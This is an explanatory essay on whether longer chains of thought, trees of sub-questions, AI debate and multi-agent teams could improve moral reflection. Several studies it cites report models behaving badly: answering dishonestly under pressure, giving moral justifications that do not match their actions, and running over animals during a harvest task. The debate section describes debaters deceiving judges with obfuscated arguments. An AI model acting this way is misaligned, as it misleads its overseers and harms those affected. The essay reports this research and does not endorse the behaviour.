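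Thinking longer also doesn't give a model facts it lacks. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at a higher setting, but its accuracy barely changed.

The closest comparison to ethics may be theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that models' correct answers to theory-of-mind questions tended to be short, while errors clustered among the long ones. The paper argues that a model can check the intermediate results of a mathematical argument, whereas a long argument about someone's state of mind mostly adds noise. Harder questions might also make models both think longer and fail more often. If the paper's explanation is right, long moral arguments probably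 have the same problem, since their steps are hard to check too.

### Longer reasoning and moral answers

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) is the most direct test on moral questions. It ran five models on 100 scenarios with thinking turned on and off. Turning thinking on changed the verdict in only 1 to 9 percent of scenarios, depending on the model. It more often changed the ethical theory that the model named as its basis, in 9 to 19 percent of scenarios.

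Thinking slightly increased agreement among the five models on the 21 scenarios where they disagreed without it. The average number of pairs in agreement rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. This result is only suggestive, because it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons Madur made. There was also no answer key, so a changed verdict might be an improvement or a mistake, and closer agreement might mean that more models made the same mistake.

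More encouragingly, three of the five models became more consistent when only details such as a person's race or nationality changed, which is progress on most moral views. But Madur used light thinking settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 reasoning tokens per question, or about 25 words, which is too few to settle whether torture is ever permissible.

*MoReBench* (2025) scores the reasoning instead of the verdict. For 1,000 dilemmas, 53 experts in moral philosophy wrote about 23,000 criteria, such as identifying a relevant consideration or explaining how two considerations interact. Each criterion has a weight from −3 to 3, and another model checks which ones a chain of thought meets. A chain of thought that meets every criterion with a positive weight and none with a negative weight scores 100.

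The score is meant to be neutral between conclusions. When experts wrote high-quality arguments for opposite answers to the same dilemmas, the two sets of arguments averaged 0.53 and 0.55, not a significant difference. A high score therefore shows that the reasoning was thorough and orderly, but not that the answer was right.

The plain *MoReBench* score is also a poor way to find out whether length helps. On similar benchmarks, longer answers tend to score higher because they have more chances to meet a criterion. *MoReBench* therefore has a second score, which is the first multiplied by 1,000 and divided by the average number of characters. A model that writes twice as much without meeting any new criteria gets half the corrected score. Since length raises the plain score and lowers the corrected one, neither shows whether the extra thinking improved the judgment.

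*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that these scores understate what models can do. Zhu and Lazar asked three leading models to write a list of criteria for each dilemma, as the philosophers had done. The lists covered 84 to 89 percent of the philosophers' criteria by weight, while the same models' ordinary answers had scored 68 to 72. Even Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, reached 86 percent with a list. Finding the relevant considerations may therefore take little depth, and many short chains could probably do it well. A list doesn't test the harder task of weighing those considerations against each other.

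*HarvestBench* (2026) measured how often AI agents drove over animals during a harvest when they could pay to avoid it. With an instruction to act morally, Claude Haiku 4.5 killed 4.5 percent of the animals when it could reason and 94.3 percent when it couldn't. Without the instruction, reasoning made little difference, and kill rates stayed high. More reasoning also stopped helping at some point. Claude Opus 4.8 killed 0.6 percent at both its lowest and highest effort settings, although the highest used two and a half times as many tokens. Reasoning seems to have helped these models act on a moral aim they had been given, which is different from working out what the aim should be.

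*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) controlled for length by having the model, before it acted, either think about what was morally at stake or do an equally long task unrelated to morality. Moral deliberation moved the model's choices closer to its own stated judgment than the other task did. Llama 3.1 violated that judgment about 30 percent as often after moral deliberation as after the other task. The content of the thinking therefore mattered, not just the number of tokens. However, if the model's judgment is bad, following it more closely will lead to bad choices.

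When a model behaves better after reasoning, the argument it wrote may not be the cause. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, found that reasoning made models more honest when honesty had a downside, but the reasoning often predicted the final choice poorly. They suggest that dishonest answers are less stable, so almost any deliberation tends to push the model back towards honesty. Kasat (2026), in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, similarly found that some models gave moral justifications that didn't match the actions they chose.

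Reasoning can also make models more selfish. In a public goods game, each player chooses whether to contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. GPT-4o cooperated 96 percent of the time when it answered at once and 33 percent of the time after a 15-step chain of thought, according to *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025). Most of the drop came within the first five or six steps. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), newer reasoning models cooperated readily with generous partners but rarely with exploitative ones. Whether either pattern is a moral failing depends on what players owe each other, which cooperation rates don't measure.

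These studies show that some reasoning often changes what models do, sometimes for the better. They give little support to the idea that moral answers keep improving as chains get longer, but they hardly test it. None of them compares one long chain with many short ones on moral questions. They also have no way to vary the depth of a problem, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did when they added stages to a bridge graph and found that short chains failed. *Bounded Morality* (2026) offers a possible starting point. Its concept of "moral depth" includes how many steps of reasoning someone applies to a moral problem. Researchers could write cases in which a given set of principles leads to a verdict only after 5, 20 or 100 dependent steps, then give one long chain and many short ones the same total number of tokens. These cases would have clear right answers, but they would test only how well models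 apply principles they have already accepted.

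## Splitting a question into a tree of short tasks

The solvers of the path puzzle could succeed with short chains of thought if they divided the work and shared their notes. For open-ended questions, the best-known way to divide the work is a tree. Someone at the top splits the question into smaller ones, and people further down answer those or split them again, then pass the answers back up.

### HCH and factored cognition

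Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a man called Hugh with a question-answering machine that gives exactly the answer Hugh would give if he had the same machine to help him. In effect, Hugh consults a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, for "humans consulting HCH", and offers it, with reservations, as his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment". HCH's answers are therefore a candidate for what a long reflection should try to find out.

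The non-profit Ought designed a version that people could actually run. Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) describes the aim of its Factored Cognition project as finding out whether people can answer difficult questions by dividing the thinking into small pieces, each done by someone who doesn't know the big picture. In the version that Ought presented that year, the procedure is roughly this:

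1. A worker receives a question, a budget and a short time limit, such as 15 minutes. They see nothing of the rest of the tree.
2. They can take notes, answer the question, or ask sub-questions and divide the budget among them.
3. A different worker takes each sub-question, follows the same rules and sends back an answer.
4. The first worker uses these answers to write their own, which goes to whoever asked.

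Messages can also contain pointers, which are references to longer documents that a worker can open when needed. Without pointers, nobody could ask why a character in a novel crashed the car, because the novel would not fit into the question.

The tree stops growing when workers answer directly or the budget runs out. HCH has no budget, so whether it stops depends on Hugh. If he always passes his question on unchanged, he creates an endless chain of copies who never do any work. Readers of Christiano's post suggested that Hugh should answer whatever he can and only ask questions that are in some sense smaller than his own. If the questions are circular, more than one set of answers can fit the definition, and Christiano agrees that it would take extra work to rule out the bad ones. Circular questions could easily arise in ethics, where the right theory of population may depend on the right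 account of welfare and vice versa.

HCH also leaves out how long the answers take, because Hugh's machine replies instantly. One reader asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and can ask ten questions. That adds up to 1.1 billion days of work, or about three million years. The elapsed time would depend on how people ask their questions.

| How each person asks their ten questions | Longest chain of work |
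|---|---|
| All at once | 10 days |
| In two rounds, the second using answers from the first | 1,023 days |
| One at a time, each using the previous answer | 1.1 billion days |

In the last row, the tree takes as long as one person doing all the work alone. So a tree saves time only to the extent that people can write their questions before seeing the answers to other questions.

### Is it wrong to farm shrimp?

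A small tree for this question could have three sub-questions, each with two more below it. The answers here are only illustrations, and the 40 percent is made up.

- Can shrimp suffer? *Possibly. Say 40 percent.*
  - Do they react to injury in ways that go beyond a reflex? *Some experiments suggest so. Others found nothing.*
  - How much does such behaviour tell us about feeling? *Something, but there is no agreed test.*
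- If they can suffer, do farms make them suffer? *On many farms, yes. Better methods would prevent much of it.*
  - What do farmers do to them? *Many crowd them, remove an eyestalk from females to make them breed, and kill them slowly.*
  - Could farmers avoid this? *Largely. They could stun the shrimp first and leave the eyestalks alone.*
- How likely does suffering have to be before it is wrong to risk causing it for food? *Well under half, if it would be serious.*
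  - What would people lose without farmed shrimp? *A food they enjoy and, for some, a living.*
  - Where do people draw the line in similar cases? *Most would not demolish a shed that had a 10 percent chance of containing a dog.*

The person at the top might conclude that shrimp farming is probably wrong the way many farms now do it, but could be acceptable on a reformed farm.

The tree has ten workers. At 15 minutes each, they do 150 minutes of work, but the longest chain is 45 minutes because all three sub-questions can start together. If the person at the top wanted to put the 40 percent into the third question, they would have to wait for the first answer, and the chain would grow to 75 minutes.

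The information that has to pass between two parts of a divided task is called the *interface*. Here it is very narrow, because the person at the top gets "40 percent" and never sees the experiments. That works if the number is all they need, but less well if the worker who chose it was unsure whether suffering is the right thing to look for.

The way the first person split the question also favors some ethical views over others. Someone who thinks animals have a right not to be killed for food would have asked about rights, and might not have cared how farmers kill the shrimp. The workers further down can't easily correct this, since they see only their own questions. Ought's remedy is to ask a sub-question about how to approach the problem before splitting it. This is sensible, but the rest of the work has to wait for the answer.

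### Checking a long chain from the middle

The shrimp question splits easily because its parts barely depend on each other's results. A tree can also help with a chain of steps that each depend on the previous one, but only under special conditions.

Suppose someone claims that a computation goes from state A to state B in T steps, where a state is everything the computation holds in memory at one moment. To check this, a worker can guess the state M halfway through. One colleague then checks that A leads to M in T/2 steps, and another checks that M leads to B in T/2 steps. They can work at the same time because each has a fixed start and a fixed end. Each then splits their half the same way. After 20 levels of halving, a million-step computation is divided into pieces of about one step each.

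The difficulty is guessing M. If the state consists of b yes-or-no facts, there are 2ᵇ possible midpoints, and a worker with no other information has to try them all. With 20 facts, there are about a million guesses at every point in the tree and roughly 10¹²⁶ tasks at the bottom.

Sharing answers would help a lot. If there were a million possible states, a million workers could pool their notes as in the path puzzle and cover a million steps in about 20 rounds. In plain HCH, separate branches can't see each other's work, so they might prove the same lemma thousands of times. Ought planned to save answers and reuse them when a question recurred. But sharing answers fails when the state is large. Twenty yes-or-no facts already allow about a million states, and a philosopher who has spent a year on a problem surely has far more than 20 in mind.

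If someone supplies the right midpoints, nobody has to guess them. Each task then splits into just two, and about a million workers at the bottom check one step each. But the only way to know a midpoint may be to carry out the first half of the computation. The tree can therefore check an existing chain of reasoning quickly, but it doesn't make the chain any quicker to produce. For moral reflection, this suggests having one very fast reasoner write the long argument while many others check its steps, which would reduce the errors that build up in long chains.

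In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger proves that HCH can carry out any computation whose memory fits into a message of manageable length. The first person does one step and sends the new state as a question to a copy, who does the next step in the same way. With pointers, HCH can carry out any computation that eventually finishes. His follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, extends the result without pointers to every problem solvable in exponential time. But in the first construction, the tree is a single line of people, so a million steps need a million levels. The construction shows that people who each work briefly can carry out a very long computation, but not that they would finish sooner than one person.

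### Debate as a path down the tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gets the midpoints from an AI that has to defend them against a rival. Suppose Alice claims that a million-step computation ends in state B and gives its state at the halfway point. If B is wrong, at least one half must contain an error, and her opponent, Bob, picks the half he thinks is wrong. Alice then gives the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. After about 20 rounds, they disagree about a single step, which a human judge can check. If Alice was honest throughout, Bob has no error to point to.

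The debate therefore follows only one path down the tree. Irving and colleagues prove that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to polynomial time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. As in the midpoint argument, the number of steps can be enormous, but the state has to be small enough for Alice to write down.

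They also suggest that the same halving works on arguments that look unavoidably long. A debater says what the first half establishes, and the debate continues with only one of the halves. This saves the judge work, but Alice still has to know what happens in the middle, which could take her exponentially many steps in the original scheme. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which the honest side needs only polynomially many steps. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes out a whole computation and Bob points to one faulty step. For a circuit of about a million logic gates, the judge needs to read at most 23 bits.

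Debate could matter a lot for a compressed reflection, since people would be its slowest participants. But a judge who has checked only one step has not followed the whole argument, so debate may give people good reason to accept a conclusion without the understanding that some would want from the reflection.

It is also less clear that debate works for moral arguments. Many moral judgments weigh several considerations, while a debate focuses on one. Irving and colleagues say that this works perfectly when the considerations combine by something as simple as addition, but may not work in general. They also point out that when a computation involves chance, a debater could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible while the final result is extremely unlikely. Moral arguments can go wrong similarly, when premises that each seem reasonable lead to a conclusion that doesn't.

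*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes another known problem, "obfuscated arguments". A debater on the wrong side builds a long, complicated argument, and their opponent can't find a short rebuttal. The theorem avoids this by assuming perfect debaters, who always know where the error is, but real debaters may only know that the conclusion looks wrong.

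### Whether ordinary thinking already works this way

Rafael Harth, who wrote a series of posts on factored cognition, conjectures that people use it whenever they work to understand something. Someone who multiplies 12 by 17 in their head will probably work out 10 times 17 and 2 times 17, then add the results. Someone choosing a present for a friend asks what her hobbies are, or what she has complained about lately. The mind can do some small tasks in one step, without the person knowing how, and it breaks anything bigger into sub-questions until it reaches tasks it can do that way.

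This seems broadly right. If a person who thinks for a century is also answering one small question after another, working through small questions can't be what is wrong with the tree. But Harth still concludes that HCH would probably fall well short of the solitary thinker, because a person in the tree can switch between asking and solving only a limited number of times before their shift ends, and has to put everything they learn into words before another worker can use it.

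Harth's argument about switching uses a simple model in which better understanding leads to better questions, so each answer increases a person's understanding by a fixed fraction c. After t questions, understanding has grown by a factor of (1 + c)ᵗ. Suppose a worker in the tree asks ten questions and each answer adds 50 percent. Their understanding grows about 58-fold. A solitary thinker who gains only a thousandth as much from each question, 0.05 percent, would overtake the worker after about 8,100 questions, which is about four months of full-time work at five minutes a question.

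The worker could ask for help choosing the questions. Harth replies that finding the perfect questions is about as hard as solving the problem, because people think of good ones only after trying to answer worse ones. The model is a guess, and Harth admits that real progress comes in jumps. Still, it explains why adding workers might not help. A bigger tree can give better answers to the ten questions, but the person at the top can still ask only ten.

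Harth is more hopeful about debate, where the debaters can already know the answer and choose the best sub-questions from the start. As in the midpoint argument, the tree works well once somebody has done the hard work, in this case finding good questions rather than midpoints.

### What short shifts and short messages might lose

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that workers on short shifts could master a deep subject. In MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he imagines workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic, understand algebra by the evening, and then stop for good. He asks how any number of them could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that relies on fairly advanced calculus. He suspects they could do it only by blindly following the rules of a larger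 program that none of them understood. He calls this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment about a man who writes Chinese by following instructions without knowing the language. The workers' good values wouldn't guarantee good results, because nobody would understand what the whole system was doing. This would be a particular problem for moral reflection, where the workers are consulted for their judgment.

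Christiano replied that he and Yudkowsky disagree about how far thinking can be divided, and that they should find simple tasks on which their predictions differ and test those. He is the more optimistic of the two, and guessed that the ten-level tree of one-day workers could roughly get from no calculus to general relativity if the workers could use pointers, though he added that most people would expect less. A reader objected that one day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus. Ought also listed this kind of learning as a hard case. Its example is a problem from the middle of a textbook, which a student can usually solve because they have absorbed the first half. Ought tentatively suggests writing out all of that knowledge, which it admits is close to what an earlier generation of AI researchers tried without success.

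Yudkowsky's objection is weaker if the workers are AIs. They would start each shift already knowing calculus and most published moral philosophy. They could also do much more thinking per shift, since at the speeds estimated earlier, a language model does as much reasoning in one hour as a person does in 28 to 560 hours. The objection would still apply to ideas that nobody has had yet. If the reflection needed a concept as far from today's ethics as calculus is from arithmetic, the workers would have to develop it during their shifts and then somehow teach it to the others.

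Wei Dai worries that short messages would lose philosophical intuition. A philosopher often feels that an argument is wrong long before being able to say why, and a worker who can return only a sentence or two may leave that feeling out. Longer messages and pointers would help, but reading them would lengthen every step of the chain. Copies of one model start with the same intuitions, so unlike strangers, they don't need to explain those to each other. But their messages could still leave out an intuition that one copy formed while working on its own part.

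The AI researcher Steven Byrnes has a different worry, about knowledge that nobody thinks to ask for. He compares the mind to a team meeting where most people sit quietly, but someone speaks up if they tried the proposed idea last week. In factored cognition, he says, each person presents a report and then leaves the room. The worker who studied shrimp farming might know that one meal can contain dozens of animals. This affects how much risk is acceptable, but the worker answering that question doesn't know to ask about it.

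One remedy is to show every draft answer to many copies and ask each whether it knows of anything that would change the answer. AI could supply the copies, and they could all read at once, so this would take little extra time. But this only works if the copies know enough about the rest of the problem to see what is relevant, which means giving up much of the isolation that defines factored cognition.

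### Whether copies would do better than people

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth thinks we already have the evidence against factoring, because companies try to divide up thinking every day and do it badly. For example, he expects a business owner who knows what she wants and a lawyer who knows the law to write a worse contract together than an owner who is also an expert in contracts. He sees the same problem between product designers and programmers. He also cites a trial by Ought in which people took turns on programming puzzles and mostly failed to build on each other's notes. He called this an uncharitable rant and says his considered views are usually kinder.

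An engineer who replied to him described a similar experience. Ten people can design a better device than any of them could alone, but only by constantly explaining things to each other, because the best way to fix a problem with the laser may be to change the algorithm. Replacing them with a hundred people who each spend a tenth of the time would wreck the project.

Wei Dai doubts that this evidence carries over to HCH, though he is sceptical of HCH too. Economists explain inefficiency in organisations by people's differing interests, which lead employees to exaggerate their contributions, for example, and sellers to hide what they know. In theory, most of these inefficiencies should disappear if everyone has the same goals. The workers in HCH are copies of one person, and their labour is free, so it matters little if coordinating them takes a lot of it. He asks why shared goals and unlimited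 labour would still not be enough.

Wentworth answers that it is hard to work out who knows what and which contribution mattered, even when everyone is honest. He says he has worked at start-ups where about 20 people mostly wanted the same thing and still had plenty of trouble coordinating. This is a fair point about people, but it only partly answers Dai, because those teams had neither identical members nor free labour. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, adds that people have to teach a complicated way of working to every new employee, while an AI model could learn it once and all its copies would know it. Wentworth accepts this difference but thinks anyone who relies on it should test it.

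His other objection applies even if no one is selfish. Suppose a worker deep in the tree ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to hear some exciting argument. If the argument is persuasive, the next worker may pass it on, and so may the one above. Workers at each level pass on the messages they most want to repeat, whether or not they are true. If one worker in a million wrote such a message, the ten-level tree would produce about 1,100 of them, and the most persuasive would have the best chance of reaching the top.

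Wentworth thinks careful workers would watch for this, and he would be more optimistic if they could also run experiments. Few experiments could expose a persuasive mistake about a moral question. Short answers would leave less room for persuasion, and Ought prefers them partly for security. But Dai's worry about lost intuitions is a reason to make answers longer, so it is hard to guard against both problems in a tree that deals with moral questions.

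## Trials of split-up reasoning with people and AI agents

The trial that Wentworth cited, in which people took turns on programming puzzles, was the first of several that Ought ran with volunteers and contractors. More recently, researchers have split much longer tasks among AI agents. The results have depended heavily on the task and whether anyone could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

### Ten minutes each on a programming problem

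*Solving math problems by relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the programming trial, which ran from September to November 2018. The 103 volunteers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that usually require a short program. An easy one is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player received the problem, a document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, someone who had seen none of the earlier work took over. The relay ended when a player computed the right answer, which the website checks automatically.

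In 48 hours of work, the players solved 4 of the 40 problems they started. Goldhaber and Evans thought one player alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem, so 48 hours of solo work should have been enough for at least 32. This comparison is rough, because nobody ran a solo group and 15 of the relays had five players or fewer. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relays of inexperienced players are probably less efficient than working alone.

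A relay has no parallel breadth, since each player waits for the one before. It tests how much progress people lose by handing a line of thought to a stranger every ten minutes, and they seem to lose a lot. One player recalled spending a whole turn reading a ten-page document. The same player got furthest on clear, self-contained jobs that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. AI agents would lose less time catching up, because they can read ten pages in seconds.

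The longest relay had 41 players and lasted nearly seven hours. It probably failed because of a single wrong line of code, which survived to the end because it was hard to find in ten minutes. The website could reject a wrong answer but couldn't show where the mistake was. A relay on a moral question wouldn't even have a way to reject wrong answers, so if an early player made a bad assumption, the last one could finish the argument without finding out.

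### Judging arguments one step at a time

Ought next tried splitting tasks into trees of sub-questions, using software that showed each person only one sub-question. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting task required an extremely large tree. In March 2019, Ought therefore began splitting up the evaluation of answers instead, partly because checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

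In one version, a judge had to say what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read only 650 characters. Two experts who had read the whole review each proposed an answer, and one of them was trying to trick the judge. The judge could ask up to six questions. Each question went to another judge, who had to choose between the two experts' replies in the same way. The resulting trees of questions also grew too large. Over two months, 22 people completed 195 assignments in a single tree without settling the question at the top. Ought then had the experts agree to explore one path down the tree, much as in debate. It also stopped expecting participants to discover good strategies by playing.

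For its next experiment, Ought (2020) prepared the arguments in advance. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, for example that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert supported the claim with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations, and a second expert added quotations against them. Each judge then assessed one step without seeing the others. Some judges estimated how likely the main claim was to be true if the subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely a subclaim was to be true given the quotations. An argument passed only if all of its steps passed.

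Of the 49 arguments, 24 were for true claims and 25 for false ones. The procedure accepted 10 of the true claims and 1 of the false ones, so it was right in 34 of 49 cases (69 percent). A simpler version, which had no subclaims and used quotations to support the main claim directly, was right in 33 of 51 cases (65 percent). The difference is too small to show that adding subclaims helped.

Even these figures are too favorable, because Ought chose how to combine the judges' estimates after seeing the data. Two other reasonable ways of combining them gave 59 and 55 percent, while rejecting every claim would have scored 51 percent. The judges disagreed widely about the same steps, so the result depended heavily on whose estimates counted.

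Some errors arose because the judges saw the review only through short quotations. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists, and it was supported by quotations in which Ebert called the characters "kids" and "brats". It was clear from the whole review that he meant immature adults, one of them a college graduate, but the evidence was hard to fit into a 200-character quotation. In another review, a long paragraph conveyed that the film was good, although no single sentence gave much indication of its quality. A moral judgment that rests on many small considerations could be just as hard to convey in a few lines.

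Ought could score the judges because its experts had read the whole review. The experiment therefore measured how well divided judgment matched the judgment of one person with all the evidence. On a moral question, the closest equivalent to such an expert would be someone who has thought about the whole problem for years. But such people often disagree with each other, so one person's verdict can't be used to score the judges.

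Ought hoped to move on to deeper trees and to claims about entire collections of books. But it had used people mainly because AI couldn't yet do open-ended reasoning, and this was changing. Byun and Stuhlmüller, who worked at Ought, recount that in June 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could do many tasks without special training. By October, Ought was building Elicit, a tool for forecasters that it hoped would eventually suggest whole decompositions of a question (*Judgmental forecasting today*, 2020). Elicit later became a research assistant built on language models. So the human trials ended with small trees, without clearly showing whether large ones would work.

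### A million steps, with a fresh agent for each

In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A third peg can hold disks along the way. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called MAKER that made every move correctly, although single models of the time usually failed with more than five or six disks.

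MAKER gives each move to a fresh agent. The agent receives only what it needs for that move, including the current position, and returns the move and the new position. It never sees the long record of earlier moves, so that record can't confuse it.

MAKER also puts each move to a vote, asking the model again and again until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, which is the worst case for voting. The right answer then wins with probability

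1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For a model that is right 99 percent of the time, a small lead makes an enormous difference.

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of finishing 1,048,575 moves without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | about 1 in 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | about 1 in 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | about 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Reaching a four-vote lead takes only a little over four votes on average, since the votes rarely disagree. A few parallel reasoners at each step can therefore make a chain reliable when it would otherwise break down after about a hundred steps. They don't shorten the run, because each move depends on the position left by the previous one. At one second per move, the run would take 12 days, however many agents voted.

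Voting still can't correct a wrong answer that the model gives more often than the right one. MAKER tries to avoid such shared errors by throwing out suspicious answers, such as those in the wrong format.

Meyerson and colleagues also knew in advance how to divide the task into steps, and they left open how to find good decompositions. MAKER needed no outside checker during the run, but every position had a correct next move, and anyone could verify the finished solution by replaying it. Moral arguments rarely come with an agreed list of moves, and the state of a half-finished argument doesn't fit into a line of text as the positions of 20 disks do. Voting on each step seems better suited to checking an existing argument than to building a new one.

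### When teams beat a single agent

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested agents on more varied work, including financial analysis, web browsing, programming and planning in a game. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, giving each the same tools and total computing. In the first kind, the agents worked independently, and in the second, they exchanged messages directly. The third had a coordinating agent that handed out tasks and checked the results, and the fourth combined a coordinator with direct messages.

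The team with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than the single agent on financial analysis, which divides easily. On game planning, where each action limits the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39 to 70 percent. Agents that exchanged messages directly gained 9.2 percent on web browsing. These are relative changes, so a 70 percent loss would lower a success rate of 50 percent to 15 percent.

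Kim and colleagues think the planning teams did badly because they had to divide a fixed token budget. Each agent had fewer tokens for its own reasoning, and the team used some of the total on messages, which left out part of what each agent knew. Fixing the total makes the comparison fair, but the result may understate how well teams would do in the long reflection, when there could be enough computing power to give every copy a full budget. But more computing power would not fix the loss of information between agents.

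By the study's measure, independent agents amplified errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator checked the results before combining them. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent when that agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks alone. Teams may therefore help less on tasks like these as models improve, though they could help again on harder tasks.

The study's statistical model explained only about 37 percent of the variation in performance, so the exact percentages probably won't carry over to other work. It was better at predicting which design would work best, and was right in 87 percent of cases not used to fit it. The researchers could tell that the planning teams were failing because every task had a way to score success. Without such a score, a team of moral reasoners could fragment its thinking just as badly and still produce a report that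 looked fine.

### What the thirtieth agent adds

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, tested 13 fairly small open models in teams of up to 30 copies of the same model. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a single agent was right 29.7 percent of the time. With 30 agents, at least one was right on 47.1 percent of the problems, so an ideal checker would have reached that score. Voting did little better than a single agent, because the right answer was often in the minority.

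Letting the agents read each other's answers and revise their own helped much more. On school arithmetic, two rounds of revision raised the accuracy of five-agent teams from 34.1 to 61.9 percent. But the gain was practically the same with one other agent (26.5 percentage points) as with 29 (26.6). Some of the gain probably didn't depend on other agents, because the instructions told agents to answer before explaining, and many of them had no chance to reason until they revised. A single agent with five times as many tokens improved by 12.4 points on its own.

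They also tested Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that is hard to look up, such as the weight of all the world's beards. One agent came within a factor of ten on 31.6 percent of these questions, and the average of 30 agents' answers did so on 33.4 percent. Averaging cancels out errors in different directions, but about 87 percent of the squared error came from biases that copies of the same model shared.

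Some moral questions look more like Fermi problems than arithmetic. Someone comparing a shrimp's suffering with a person's has to estimate a quantity, and can't tell from any intermediate step whether the estimate is a hundred times too high. Fortuna and Bertalanič could measure their models' bias because they had reference answers. Without reference answers, people could easily mistake close agreement among 30 copies for accuracy.

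Larger teams also put more work into coordination. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. Tokens used per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose. One likely reason for the rise is that the number of possible pairs grows much faster than the team, from 28 with eight agents to 496 with 32. The result is evidence of how much work coordination takes, but it doesn't show that eight is the best team size, because tokens per agent don't measure the software's quality or how soon it was ready.

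### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

In September 2026, about 10,000 AI agents solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, even though a group of that size contains almost 50 million pairs. The problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each, asks whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that it can. Under a smooth outside force, a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. The agents finished about 88 hours after the first one started, at a cost that OpenAI executives put in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

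OpenAI divided the agents into groups and gave them different versions of the problem. Some groups had to prove that flows stay smooth, and others that they can break down. Agents could message others in their group, search a saved copy of the internet and run code. Later, staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to gather the most useful insights from each group and put them into new prompts. The group that found the proof had received insights this way.

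Part of the work clearly happened in sequence. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, and showed that these equations can also break down. OpenAI's staff then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising of the prize problems, moved agents to it from the other problems and gave the agents the Euler result. If the Euler group started at the same time as the first agents, only about 38 hours remained for the steps that built on its result.

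OpenAI doesn't say how long the longest chain of dependent steps was, but its totals allow a rough estimate. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion tokens across 10,000 agents, an average of 13 million each, or 41 tokens a second for 88 hours. A person speaking at a normal pace would need about half a working year to say one agent's share aloud, and about 5,400 working years to say all of it.

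A single agent could have run faster than this average, which includes any time spent waiting. At the speeds estimated earlier for ChatGPT Pro, an agent reasoning continuously for 88 hours would do between 1.2 and 25 working years of reasoning. The longest chain was therefore probably shorter than a human career, perhaps much shorter, while the total was thousands of years. But that total includes dead ends and repeated work, so it doesn't show how many agents the problem needed. Runs with 100 or 1,000 agents on the same problem would help to answer this, but OpenAI reports none. The agents sent 2.7 million messages, only about three per agent per hour, so most of the work seems to have happened between messages.

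The agents also supplied the last part of a chain of reasoning that had already taken people years. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the proof relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Martínez-Zoroa introduced new techniques in his 2021 dissertation, and by 2023 the two had used them to make a version of the Euler equations break down. Their method combined infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the force it required was not smooth. The agents had to find a way to make that force smooth.

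How much they supplied is also in dispute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on closely related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, partly using OpenAI's models. Quanta Magazine reports that Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from this work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw it, but can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

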